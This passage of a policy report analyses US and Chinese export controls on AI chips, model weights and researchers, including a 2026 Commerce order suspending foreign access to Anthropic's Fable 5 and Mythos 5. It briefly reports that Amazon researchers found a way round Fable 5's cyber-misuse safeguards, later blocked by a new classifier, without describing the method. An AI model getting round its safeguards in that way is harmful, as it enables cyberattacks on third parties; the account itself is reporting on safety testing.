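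There are also good arguments that the section does not cover the laboratory. BIS said it aimed to prevent companies from getting round existing restrictions, and its instructions on checking customers focus on ownership or control from China and the other embargoed countries. Microsoft's laboratory is under US control. If the laboratory is only an office of a US company, it also has no separate headquarters. On balance, the section probably does not apply to it, but a company that needs thousands of chips abroad for a Chinese subsidiary should ask BIS first. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027 and may still clarify the point.

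Other chip rules use different tests, and some of them clearly cover the laboratory:

| What the company wants to do | What matters | Is a licence needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Install advanced chips at the Beijing laboratory | The chips' destination | Yes, in general |
| Install them at its Singapore laboratory | The destination and the parent's headquarters | No, if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports |
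| Let the Beijing team use chips in the United States | Nothing has been exported | No |
| Let the Beijing team use more than 12 million TPP in another country | The user's headquarters and ultimate parent | Probably not |
| Reserve most of a small foreign data centre for the Beijing team | The user's headquarters and ultimate parent | Probably not, but the limit of 12 million TPP does not apply |

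The first row is the most important for a US company. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that the older rules restrict exports of advanced chips directly to China and to companies headquartered there. The restriction on exports to China still applies if the recipient has a US parent, though the US parent may help with the licence application. Mondaq's *China Semiconductor Export Regulations, Episode V* (2024) describes one set of end-use controls under which BIS presumed that it would approve licences for most users headquartered in the United States.

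The last row comes from section 744.23, which dates from 2023 and restricts chips supplied "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS now counts chips in a foreign data centre as supplied for a company if that company remotely uses more than half of the centre's computing power. It argues that the rule always had this meaning and advises companies that broke it to report themselves. The National Law Review article mocks BIS for imposing a prohibition retroactively. Under this interpretation, even a cluster of 100 chips in Japan could need a licence if the Beijing laboratory was its main user and BIS treated the laboratory as a Chinese company.

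The new section may affect Microsoft's Chinese customers more than its Chinese researchers. ByteDance, which is headquartered in China, spends heavily on AI models through Microsoft, and Microsoft serves Chinese customers from places such as Singapore. According to Holland & Knight, BIS's explanation of the rule extends it to data centres whose customers provide AI models to Chinese companies. The exception for systems that only recommend products or content does not cover systems that generate new content, such as language models. WilmerHale notes that the rule has no exception for data centres run by US companies. Data centres that already provide this much computing power to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to obtain a licence if they want to continue.

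BIS's authority to do all this is uncertain. It had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it power over remote access to chips, but Congress has not passed the bill. WilmerHale points out that BIS is now claiming at least some of that power anyway. A court might decide that BIS can control the sale or transfer of a chip but not the service of letting someone use it from another country.

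### The argument over published weights

Under the January 2025 rule, a company could have needed a licence to send the weights of a large closed model to its Beijing laboratory, and BIS might well have refused it. If the company had then published the same weights, the laboratory and everyone else in China could have downloaded them lawfully. Even the strict security standards for data centres ended with a statement that they did not prevent "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code".

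Critics consider this exclusion backwards, because a company cannot undo publication. Sending a file to one laboratory is also hard to reverse, but the company knows who has the file and can discipline its own staff for passing it on. *The Open Weight Paradox* criticises BIS for creating a control on weights and then exempting most of them. The exclusion could also encourage a company to publish a model to avoid applying for a licence. A company is unlikely to do this with a valuable frontier model, because competitors would get it too. It is more plausible with a small research model that the company never planned to sell, such as WizardLM-2, but such a model would probably not need a licence anyway.

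Defenders of the exclusion say open research depends on it. Researchers share papers, code and models with colleagues in many countries, and few universities could apply for a licence every time. Publication also lets outsiders look for faults, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's models and OctoAI with WizardLM-2.

Free-speech law is another obstacle to controlling publication. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about encryption, a federal appeals court ruled that the First Amendment protects computer source code. The protection may be weaker for model weights, since programmers read source code to understand one another's ideas and nobody can read billions of weights that way. But US courts are especially suspicious of rules that require official permission to publish, and BIS would have to defend a licence requirement against that objection.

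The argument that export controls are futile is strong for models that are already public. Making it illegal to send WizardLM-2 to people who already had a copy would have achieved nothing. The argument is much weaker against a check before first publication, when the company still has the only copies. Even then, stopping a US release protects very little if Z.ai or Moonshot AI has already published an equally capable model, but a delay could matter if no comparable model is public.

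Export licensing would still be a poor way to carry out that check on a small fine-tuned model. BIS would mainly consider who might receive the weights and how they might use them, whereas the missing WizardLM-2 test concerned what the model would say to any user. The company's own release review can check that faster. For the most capable models, requiring notice would be less drastic than requiring a licence. Developers who publish some kinds of encryption source code already have to notify the US government. A similar rule for weights, with a waiting period, would give CAISI time to test a model while its developer could still hold it back.

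Any such rule needs a defensible threshold, and there is little evidence on which to base one. NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications, recommended that the government first collect evidence on the risks of powerful open-weight models, and require audits of AI developers where appropriate. The 2025 control could have provided some of that evidence, since applicants would have had to tell BIS which closed weights they wanted to send abroad and to whom, but BIS stopped enforcing it before companies had to apply.

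## The June 2026 order that cut foreign staff off from Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic, the San Francisco developer of the Claude models, that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The order did not rely on the Commerce Department's 2025 control on model weights, which the department never enforced.

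The order is the clearest case so far of the US government using export law to decide which of a company's own researchers may use its models, though neither of the models it covered came from a team in China. If Microsoft received a similar order, it would have to cut off almost everyone at its Beijing laboratory from the named model, even if the company's own rules allowed them to use it.

### From launch to restoration

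Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says they share one underlying model. Fable 5, which has strong safeguards, went to the general public. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. The government acted after it learned that Amazon researchers had found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks.

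Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on a Friday, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for every customer. A Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026) says Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, which gave Anthropic a strong reason not to guess which users were foreign.

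| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who could use the models afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | Fable 5: the public. Mythos 5: selected partners |
| 12 June | Lutnick requires a licence for all foreign persons | No customers, because Anthropic shuts both models down |
| 26 June | Lutnick exempts listed organisations and some foreign staff, for Mythos 5 only | Mythos 5: listed organisations. Fable 5: no customers |
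| 30 June | Lutnick withdraws the licence requirement | No immediate change |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access | Fable 5: the public. Mythos 5: approved organisations |

The 26 June list included more than 100 organisations, all US-based companies and federal agencies (Fortune, 2026). The exemption also covered the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

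Accounts of how the order ended differ. Anthropic said the government had lifted the controls on both models, and 9to5Mac, quoting Politico, reported the same. But S&P Global (2026) called it a partial reversal, and National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* described Mythos 5 in July as still limited to approved US institutions. Most likely, the government had dropped the licence requirement but Anthropic was still working out with officials which partners could have Mythos 5, so the change would have made little difference to a foreign company waiting for access.

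### Foreign persons and foreign nationals

Anthropic and most of the press wrote that the order covered "foreign nationals". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reads Lutnick's letter in the EAR's narrower sense of "foreign person", which excludes permanent residents and refugees. Under that reading, a Chinese citizen with a green card could lawfully have kept using both models at Anthropic, but a Canadian on a work visa could not.

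| Person | Foreign person? | Licence needed from 12 June | Licence needed from 26 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic researcher, US citizen born in Shanghai | No | For neither model | For neither model |
| Anthropic researcher, Chinese citizen with a green card | No | For neither model | For neither model |
| Anthropic researcher, Chinese citizen on a work visa | Yes | For both | For Fable 5 only |
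| Engineer on a work visa at a company on the 26 June list | Yes | For both | For Fable 5 only |
| Canadian programmer in Toronto whose US employer is not on the list | Yes | For both | For both |
| Tester at the UK's AI Security Institute | Yes | For both | For both, unless the institute was on the list |

Because of the exemption of 26 June, there were four days when an Anthropic researcher on a work visa could use Mythos 5 but needed a licence for Fable 5, even though Fable 5 had more safeguards. When Lutnick wrote the letter, he was probably thinking about which customers to trust with Mythos 5, not about who would be repairing Fable 5.

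An employer who took "foreign national" in its everyday sense would have locked out green-card holders unnecessarily and might also have broken employment law. The EAR take their category of "protected individual" from an immigration statute that forbids many kinds of discrimination by citizenship status, so a company that excludes a refugee as a precaution may violate that statute.

Anthropic's customers had the same problem with their own foreign staff, including those who never logged in to Claude. For example, a US bank might use a code-checking tool that automatically switches to the newest Claude model. If an Indian engineer on a work visa submits code and the tool passes it to Fable 5, a foreign person has used a restricted model, even though she has never opened Claude. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies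 to look for such indirect connections, including alternative model names and automatic fallbacks, and to record when they cut them off.

### Repairing and testing a model without foreign staff

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) pointed out that a restriction on foreign employees could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on Fable 5's safeguards in the month before launch by moving staff from other teams. It has not said how many were foreign persons.

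From the evening of 12 June, a hypothetical safeguards team of ten with four members on work visas would have had only six people who could test Fable 5. The other four could not have sent it test prompts, read its answers or checked whether a repaired filter worked. They could still have written general code and run experiments on older models such as Opus 4.8.

Within eighteen days, Anthropic had made the repair by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. The company has not said whether the order slowed the work.

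The restriction also applied to outside testers. The UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. Under the EAR, foreign governments and their agencies are foreign persons, so the British institute would have needed a licence to test the repaired version before 30 June. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, tested both the old and new safeguards. But CAISI is part of the department that had ordered the restriction, so a second opinion from the British institute would have been especially useful.

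Even without such an order, the deemed-export rule can affect foreign testers. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* warns that testing a model's knowledge of weapons could release controlled information to the tester, who usually reads the answer before anyone can classify it.

The State Department's rules on military technology, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), are stricter than the EAR on this point. The department's policy is to refuse ITAR licences for Chinese nationals. Just Security concludes that laboratories may have to exclude these employees from some weapons tests, though not from working with models in general. A laboratory could still test dangerous requests in Chinese if it has enough US citizens and permanent residents who read the language.

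A team in Beijing would face greater practical difficulty. If BIS named a model the team had built, headquarters would need a licence to return repaired weights or to let the team use a version running in Redmond. The team could probably keep working on copies that had never left China, but headquarters would then be testing a different version from the one the team had.

An order like this works only if the company has not released the model's weights. Anthropic could shut Fable 5 down in hours because it ran on servers controlled by Anthropic or by companies it had contracts with. A similar letter about WizardLM-2 would have restricted little if it had been sent after the model's weights were published.

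### The two legal grounds

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce had regularly sent is-informed letters to US companies that exported chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Those earlier letters usually concerned particular customers, while the letter to Anthropic concerned every foreign person in the world.

Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

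Section 744.22(b) fits the stated worry but doesn't explain why the restriction was so broad. Reuters reported in iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* that Lutnick warned of diversion to China, Russia and other countries of concern. Yet he also required a licence for a Canadian lawyer or a Japanese student. The government could argue that a restriction on Chinese users alone would be easy to avoid, because a Chinese intelligence officer might use a front company in Toronto. That argument is reasonable for anonymous customers but much weaker for Anthropic's employees, whose identities and work histories the company already knows.

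Section 4817 mentions informing a company that it needs a licence as one form of interim control, but it poses a procedural difficulty because it concerns technologies that officials have already identified through an interagency process. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick on 18 June whether his department had followed the required interagency and public-notice process. They also asked for the factual basis of the military intelligence risk and whether other companies' models had the same abilities.

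Both grounds also depend on whether using a model counts as an export. BIS had answered a similar question in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014. According to Mayer Brown, companies have relied on these opinions to conclude that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. The opinions were still on BIS's website when Lutnick sent his letter.

There are three things that a foreign person might receive from Anthropic, and the case for calling each one an export is different.

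- **The weights.** Somebody who receives a copy has the model itself, and Rozenshtein and Harvard Law Review agree that this is the best fit for export law. But customers never receive the weights. A control on them would affect only employees who can reach them and who are neither citizens nor permanent residents.
- **Use of the running model.** A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access does not count if it does not reveal the technology, and a Fable 5 user sees only answers.
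- **A particular answer.** Rozenshtein suggests that the order might be justified because some answers are themselves controlled technology. But that would require looking at individual answers, and Lutnick restricted the models as a whole.

The government's best reply on ordinary use is that a competitor can acquire some of a model's abilities from its answers, through distillation. Harvard Law Review responds with a comparison to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the human-readable source code from object code, but the EAR do not treat giving object code to a foreign person in the United States as a deemed export. The comparison helps Anthropic but is not exact, because distillation may be more practical than reconstructing source code. Anthropic itself has often complained about distillation by Chinese laboratories.

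Harvard Law Review also suggests that Anthropic could have used the published exclusion, since Fable 5 was available to the public. That argument seems weaker, because nobody could download or share a copy of the model.

The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to give BIS power over remote use, which suggests it doubted that BIS already had that power. Since BIS issued its November rule on remote use of chips, the letter to Anthropic no longer looks like a one-time improvisation under pressure.

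The order's legal basis was therefore strongest for the few foreign employees who could handle the weights and weaker for the customers whose misuse the government feared. Nobody in the government had complained about those employees.

A published rule would have been easier to defend. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could identify the technical features that concern it and list them under 0Y521, a temporary category for newly controlled items. Developers could then check whether their models were covered and set up nationality checks before launch, instead of shutting everything down on a Friday evening.

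### The government's defence and Anthropic's objections

An administration official told Axios that the government sent the letter only after it had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both sides had shown how to bypass the safeguards and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved it before the launch. Both accounts could be true, because Amazon's report may have reached officials after they approved the model.

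Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, defended the decision at a House hearing in July. S&P Global reports that members asked him about a claim that Amazon's chief executive had called the White House. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, adding that the government had evaluated the risk itself. He named CAISI as the part of the department that does such assessments.

Kessler's reference to CAISI is awkward for the government if Anthropic's account is right. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the original and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. CAISI may still have thought the remaining risk was too high, or it may have reached this view of the safeguards only after the order. Neither the government nor Anthropic has published the evaluation.

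Kessler also confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications, had not reviewed the letter. He said no review was necessary. That is reasonable for an ordinary is-informed letter under section 744.22(b), but it does not answer the House members' question about section 4817.

Anthropic complied with the order but disputed the reasons for it. In its statement of 12 June, the company said it had received only verbal evidence of one narrow weakness, and that other public models could produce the same results. It argued that no leading developer could release a new model if the government applied this standard to everyone. Within two days, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had signed an open letter supporting the company.

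Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to stop a release. In an essay published that same month, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for such a power, with protections against political favouritism. The company wanted Congress to define the process in law and base it on technical facts.

Some observers suspected the government of singling out Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after it refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to restrict comparable models from other companies, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had publicly celebrated the order. This does not prove that the security concern was a pretext. Lutnick could have answered the suspicion by publishing criteria that applied to everyone, but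 he withdrew the order without doing so.

Executive Order 14409, which Trump had signed ten days before the letter, set up voluntary sharing of advanced models with the government, but the letter put pressure on companies to cooperate. Asked at the hearing what would make the next company cooperate, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that on 26 June, before the hearing, OpenAI gave its new GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners. OpenAI may have been responding to the letter, or it may have reached a similar conclusion on its own.

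Foreign governments noticed how quickly Washington could cut off their access to American AI. At the G7 summit in June, French President Emmanuel Macron warned that such cutoffs would harm US AI companies as well as the economies that depended on them, National Law Review reports. The Congressional Research Service found that the shutdown had revived efforts abroad to rely less on American AI, according to MeriTalk. Chinese open-weight models are an obvious alternative, since nobody can switch off a downloaded copy.

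### Legion LegalTech v. United States

The only known court challenge to the order came from a customer. Legion LegalTech, a US company that makes software for trial lawyers, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June. Some of its programmers were Canadians working in Canada. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* reports that the company called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential" because it could not recover the time it lost to competitors. Its competitors had lost Fable 5 too, so the claim may have been hard to prove.

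Legion argued that Lutnick had exceeded his authority under the Export Control Reform Act and other statutes (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026)). The act exempts most BIS decisions from the usual procedure for challenging a federal agency, so a plaintiff has a better chance of a hearing if it claims that the agency had no power to act. Legion also argued that Fable 5 was "informational material", which US sanctions law protects, but Lutnick had not relied on sanctions law.

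No judge ruled on any of this. Legion dropped the case within days of the order's withdrawal (Sawicki, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, 7 July 2026). Its lawyer Diana Shutzer said the case had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process" (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026). Without a ruling, BIS can send another company the same kind of letter, and that company will not know whether it is lawful. If BIS withdraws that letter after a few weeks too, a court may again have no chance to decide.

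### Exclusion, vetting and help from the government

A company that expects such an order can keep foreign persons away from its best models. It only has to check immigration status, which is quick and leaves little room for argument. Before the June executive order, US officials considered requiring this of every leading laboratory but dropped the idea after companies objected, according to a report in The Information that Just Security cites. The approach treats a British safety researcher the same as a Chinese intelligence officer, and it does nothing about a US citizen who sells secrets.

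Just Security proposes checking people according to what their jobs allow them to do. Defence and chip companies already use technology control plans, which are written rules on who may see controlled technology and how the company enforces them. An AI laboratory could adapt these plans, with stricter checks for more sensitive work:

| Work | Proposed check |
|---|---|
| Most jobs | Immigration status and government lists of restricted people |
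| Querying unreleased models, or running weapons and cyber tests | Also travel, business ties and contacts with certain countries |
| Copying raw weights or switching off safeguards | Also a detailed questionnaire and continuing checks, as for a security clearance |

A laboratory would also have to log prompts and answers. Logging who opened a controlled document, as a defence company can, would not be enough, because a language model can produce controlled information that was never in a document. The logs would help the laboratory find misuse, but they would contain any dangerous information the model had produced, so access to them would need limits too.

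Some jobs would still need a licence. Each application covers one person and includes a résumé, and the employee must stay away from the controlled work while waiting for a decision. Citizens of some partner countries can use exceptions for certain technologies, but according to Just Security, no comparable exception exists for Chinese nationals.

Privacy law makes thorough checks on employees difficult in California, where most of the leading laboratories are based. An employer that hires an outside investigator must tell the employee what the investigation covers, get written permission and offer a copy of the report. These rules protect people against mistakes and rumours, but they could also let a spy find out what the company knows.

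About a week before the letter to Anthropic, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to work with willing AI companies to protect their most advanced models. That work could include "assisting with personnel vetting". Just Security suggests that an agency could keep the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation on whether to allow access.

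Government agencies can find foreign intelligence contacts that a private investigator would miss. But an employee could lose access to her work because of a secret report she cannot correct. Companies may also hesitate to send staff records to a government that is in dispute with them, as Anthropic was with the Pentagon. Any such scheme would need to let employees appeal, perhaps to an official who can see the evidence and did not make the original recommendation.

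### Espionage and the supply of researchers

Insiders do pose a threat. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors said he had copied thousands of pages about Google's AI chips and supercomputing systems to a personal account while secretly working with technology companies in China.

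Ding's conviction supports checks on staff more than it supports an order like the one in June. He took documents about hardware, while Lutnick's order restricted the use of two models. Prosecutors described Ding as a Chinese national, but he would not have been a foreign person under the EAR if he had a green card. The clearest warning signs were in his conduct. He had discussed a senior job at one Chinese company and founded another without telling Google, and reviews of outside business ties are meant to find such dealings.

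Claims that Chinese spies are already working inside the leading AI laboratories are much harder to assess. Amodei said in March 2025 that people were surely trying to steal the laboratories' methods and might be succeeding, but he identified no case. Such claims could well be true, since a successful spy would not appear in any court record, but they do not establish how many spies there are or whether excluding people by nationality would catch them.

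The effect of excluding foreign staff is easier to estimate. Just Security, citing the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research group, reports that about 70 per cent of leading US-based AI researchers were born or educated abroad as of July 2023. For China alone, the usual source is the Global AI Talent Tracker from the think tank MacroPolo, which found that 38 per cent of leading AI researchers at US institutions had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than had earned one in the United States. Just Security attributes the 38 per cent figure to papers from a 2024 conference, but MacroPolo based it on papers from 2022.

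These figures overstate how many people an order would exclude, because many researchers who studied in China now have green cards or US citizenship. They also cover people who wrote successful research papers, and the staff of a company that publishes little may be different. But even a quarter of that 38 per cent would be nearly one in ten of the country's leading researchers, before counting anyone from India, Canada or Europe.

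The Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours a less confrontational foreign policy, argues that excluding people by nationality would push talent elsewhere and speed up China's own development. It supports tighter controls in clearly defined sensitive areas instead. Many of the engineers who left Microsoft after its relocation offers stayed in China and joined its competitors there, which is consistent with the institute's argument.

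On this evidence, checks based on a person's work are better than excluding people by nationality, at least for staff in the United States. They would have had a reasonable chance of catching Ding, and they would let most foreign researchers continue working. They are harder to carry out in Beijing, where neither a US employer nor a US agency can easily investigate a person's ties to the state. A company can get more protection there by limiting the work itself. A researcher who fine-tunes a small public model does not need the weights of an unreleased one from headquarters, and if she cannot reach them, it matters much less whether the company has judged her correctly.

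## China's controls on AI technology and researchers leaving the country

Chinese law restricts what a laboratory in Beijing may send abroad, even if a US company owns the laboratory. China's technology import and export regulations define an export as a transfer of technology out of China through trade, investment or technical cooperation. A model that a Beijing laboratory sends to its parent company in Redmond may therefore be an export under Chinese law, even though it is not one under US law.

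In 2026 the Chinese government used or extended its controls on the sale of AI companies, the export of AI models and the travel of AI researchers. Meta's purchase of Manus prompted much of this.

### Meta's purchase of Manus

Manus is an AI agent that carries out tasks such as market research and coding with little supervision. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, was a Chinese start-up with offices in Beijing and Wuhan, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). The company launched Manus in March 2025 and raised $75 million that May from investors led by the US firm Benchmark. China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) reports that the company then closed its Chinese offices, laid off employees and reincorporated in Singapore, which took it outside US restrictions on investing in Chinese AI companies. Meta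 announced in late December 2025 that it was buying Butterfly Effect for more than $2 billion.

In January the Chinese authorities began reviewing Meta's purchase of the AI startup Manus. The review involved the state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), as well as the commerce ministry and the antitrust regulator, according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. In March the authorities barred two Manus co-founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from leaving China, according to a Financial Times report cited in Liu (2026), *China blocks Meta’s acquisition of Chinese-founded AI startup Manus*. On 27 April the NDRC prohibited foreign investment in Manus and told the parties to cancel the deal. Meta replied that the purchase had "complied fully with applicable law".

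The NDRC's statement was brief, and Herald Business' *China tightens exit rules to curb technology and talent outflows* notes that the authorities disclosed no specific reasons. Two areas of law were involved:

- **Investment review.** The NDRC leads security reviews of foreign investment, and the order took that form. China's rules on these reviews cover direct and indirect investment inside China, yet Meta had bought a Singapore company. The NDRC may have thought that enough of the business was still in China, or it may have treated the move to Singapore as a step in the sale. It has not said.
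- **Export control.** The review also examined whether the deal broke export control and technology transfer law, according to Small (2026), in *Meta Thought It Had a $2 Billion Deal for AI Startup Manus*. In July, Reuters' sources said that China had opened investigations in 2026 into Manus and other AI start-ups that had moved abroad (The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026)). No finding against Manus is publicly known.

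Undoing the purchase took months because Meta had already connected Manus to its internal systems and some Manus executives had joined Meta. By mid-June Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus, according to *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026). On 11 August Manus announced that it was becoming independent again. It told some users that it would delete whatever they had generated since 29 December and gave them until 23 August to make copies. *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026) reports that Manus attributed the deletion to regulatory requirements "in specific parts of the world". It is unclear who bought Meta's stake, at what price, and whether the two founders may now travel.

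### Whether moving a team abroad ends Chinese jurisdiction

Moving to Singapore did not put Manus beyond the Chinese government's reach in practice. The founders were in China when the authorities barred them from leaving, and Meta earns billions of dollars a year from Chinese advertisers. These facts gave both companies strong reasons to comply with the order even if its legal basis was weak. Neither company is known to have challenged it in court, so China's claim to jurisdiction over a Singapore company remains untested.

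The authorities have since made that claim easier to support. On 16 October 2026 the commerce ministry began requiring exporters to register certain AI technology before exporting it. Among other cases, they must register when ownership or control of "domestic technology" passes to a foreign entity. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) concludes that this in effect writes the Manus case into the rules, and that a similar sale would need an export licence once the planned controls are final. Much would still depend on what "domestic" means. A start-up that carried its code from Wuhan to Singapore clearly began with domestic technology, but it could better argue that the restriction no longer applied if its Singapore staff later replaced all of that code.

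When a US company moves its own researchers out of Beijing, as Microsoft has offered to do, there is no purchase for the NDRC to cancel. But the researchers might still take controlled code or methods with them, and those who remain Chinese citizens can face an exit ban when they visit China.

The case could also backfire on Beijing. Liu reports that analysts had warned that cancelling the deal might lead founders to start their companies abroad, so neither the companies nor their technology would be in China to begin with. But the public reaction in China suggests that the government had support. Some people on social media called the sale "treacherous" because the buyer came from the country that was restricting China's access to chips.

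### The technology export catalogue

China lists controlled technologies in its Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export. Companies may not export prohibited technologies and need a licence to export restricted ones. They can export other technologies without a licence but must register the contract.

An exporter of restricted technology applies to its provincial commerce department before it negotiates seriously with the foreign recipient. Officials have 30 working days to review the trade and technical aspects. If they approve, the exporter receives a letter of intent, signs the contract and submits it for the licence, which takes up to 15 more working days. A team that sends a new version of its weights to headquarters every week could not follow this procedure unless one licence covered the whole project.

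The catalogue has included some AI technology since 2020, when the government added several entries while the first Trump administration was trying to force the sale of TikTok's US business. The best-known entry covers personalised recommendation. Another entry covers speech synthesis, including methods of preparing speech recordings and predicting the features of speech from text. If that entry was still in force in August 2025, it may have applied to VibeVoice. No Chinese authority is known to have raised the matter.

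The October 2026 proposal goes much further and would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Of the AI entries, six would be banned from export and 17 would require a licence, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an article by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. Comments closed on 15 November, and the proposal was still a draft on 20 November, when the law firm Akin published *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

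The main entry for models would require a licence for the core technology of any large model that meets one of three conditions:

1. Its training took at least 10²⁶ operations. ChinaTalk, using estimates by the research group Epoch AI, puts the largest Chinese training runs at about 2 × 10²⁵, a fifth of that.
2. It has at least two trillion parameters. Only four Chinese models released since mid-2024 do, including Kimi K3.
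3. It is among the world's top ten in a mainstream evaluation of overall performance, specialised ability, usage, safety, training efficiency or something similar.

"Core technology" includes weights, important intermediate versions, source code, the model's design, and methods for making training or use more efficient. A laboratory could therefore need a licence to send a training method abroad, even if it doesn't send the model.

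WizardLM-2 8x22B would have been far below the first two limits. It is harder to predict whether it would have met the third condition. The team claimed that the model came close to GPT-4, and one good result in a recognised ranking might have been enough to qualify. A small model could also qualify by being unusually cheap to train.

Other entries restrict models based on their training data. The proposal would prohibit the export of models that are trained on China's "core data" and offered as services, and would require a licence for those trained on "important data", meaning information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. Jincheng Tongda & Neal point out that the restriction could apply even if the data never leaves China. An exception applies if important data makes up no more than 0.1 per cent of the training data and the company meets other conditions,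 such as preventing the model from reproducing that data.

Some entries would restrict safety tools. According to Akin, a system that detects artificial audio, images or video would need a licence if its accuracy and recall (the share of fakes it catches) were both at least 98 per cent. If the Beijing laboratory built a detector for cloned voices that met both thresholds, it might need permission to send it to Redmond, although it could send a small voice-cloning model without permission.

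### Whether sending or publishing weights counts as an export

Sending weights from a Chinese subsidiary to its US parent probably counts as an export, because the regulations have no general exception for transfers within a company. Many of these subsidiaries work under contracts that give the parent ownership of whatever they develop. A company could argue that the parent owned the weights from the start, so the subsidiary had nothing to transfer. This argument is untested, and the weights would still have left China.

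It is less certain whether the registration rule of October 2026 covers such transfers. The rule lists sales of technology, licences to use it abroad (including licences for model weights) and changes of control, and lets the ministry add other cases. The registration form also has a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk suggests may refer to open-source publication and to sharing code within a group of companies.

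| What the laboratory wants to do | Registration rule, in force since 16 October 2026 | Proposed catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Send its parent a small fine-tuned model | Probably nothing to register | No licence, unless the model meets the ranking or training-data conditions |
| Send its parent a model above a threshold | Register before a sale or licence; otherwise unclear | Licence, possibly automatic for joint research |
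| Publish the weights of a model above a threshold | Unclear | Licence, probably automatic |
| Pass on weights that are already public | Nothing to register | No licence |
| Let foreign users query a model that stays in China | Probably nothing to register | No licence |
| Install a model above a threshold on servers abroad | Register if this involves a licence; otherwise unclear | Licence, possibly automatic if the Chinese provider owns the servers |

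The third row shows an important difference from US law, which does not require permission to publish weights. The Chinese proposal excludes technology that is already public, but the ministry has promised automatic licences for open-source exports, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The ministry apparently considers the first upload an export, since it would not need a licence otherwise. Even an automatic licence would give officials a record of the release, and they could later make licences harder to get. Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn companies not to rely on these easier procedures until the final rules appear.

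### Approval to travel and exit bans

The Chinese government restricts travel by AI researchers in two ways that people often confuse. An unpublished rule requires certain people to get approval before each trip. A published regulation, in force since 15 September 2026, lets officials bar people who have broken certain rules from leaving the country.

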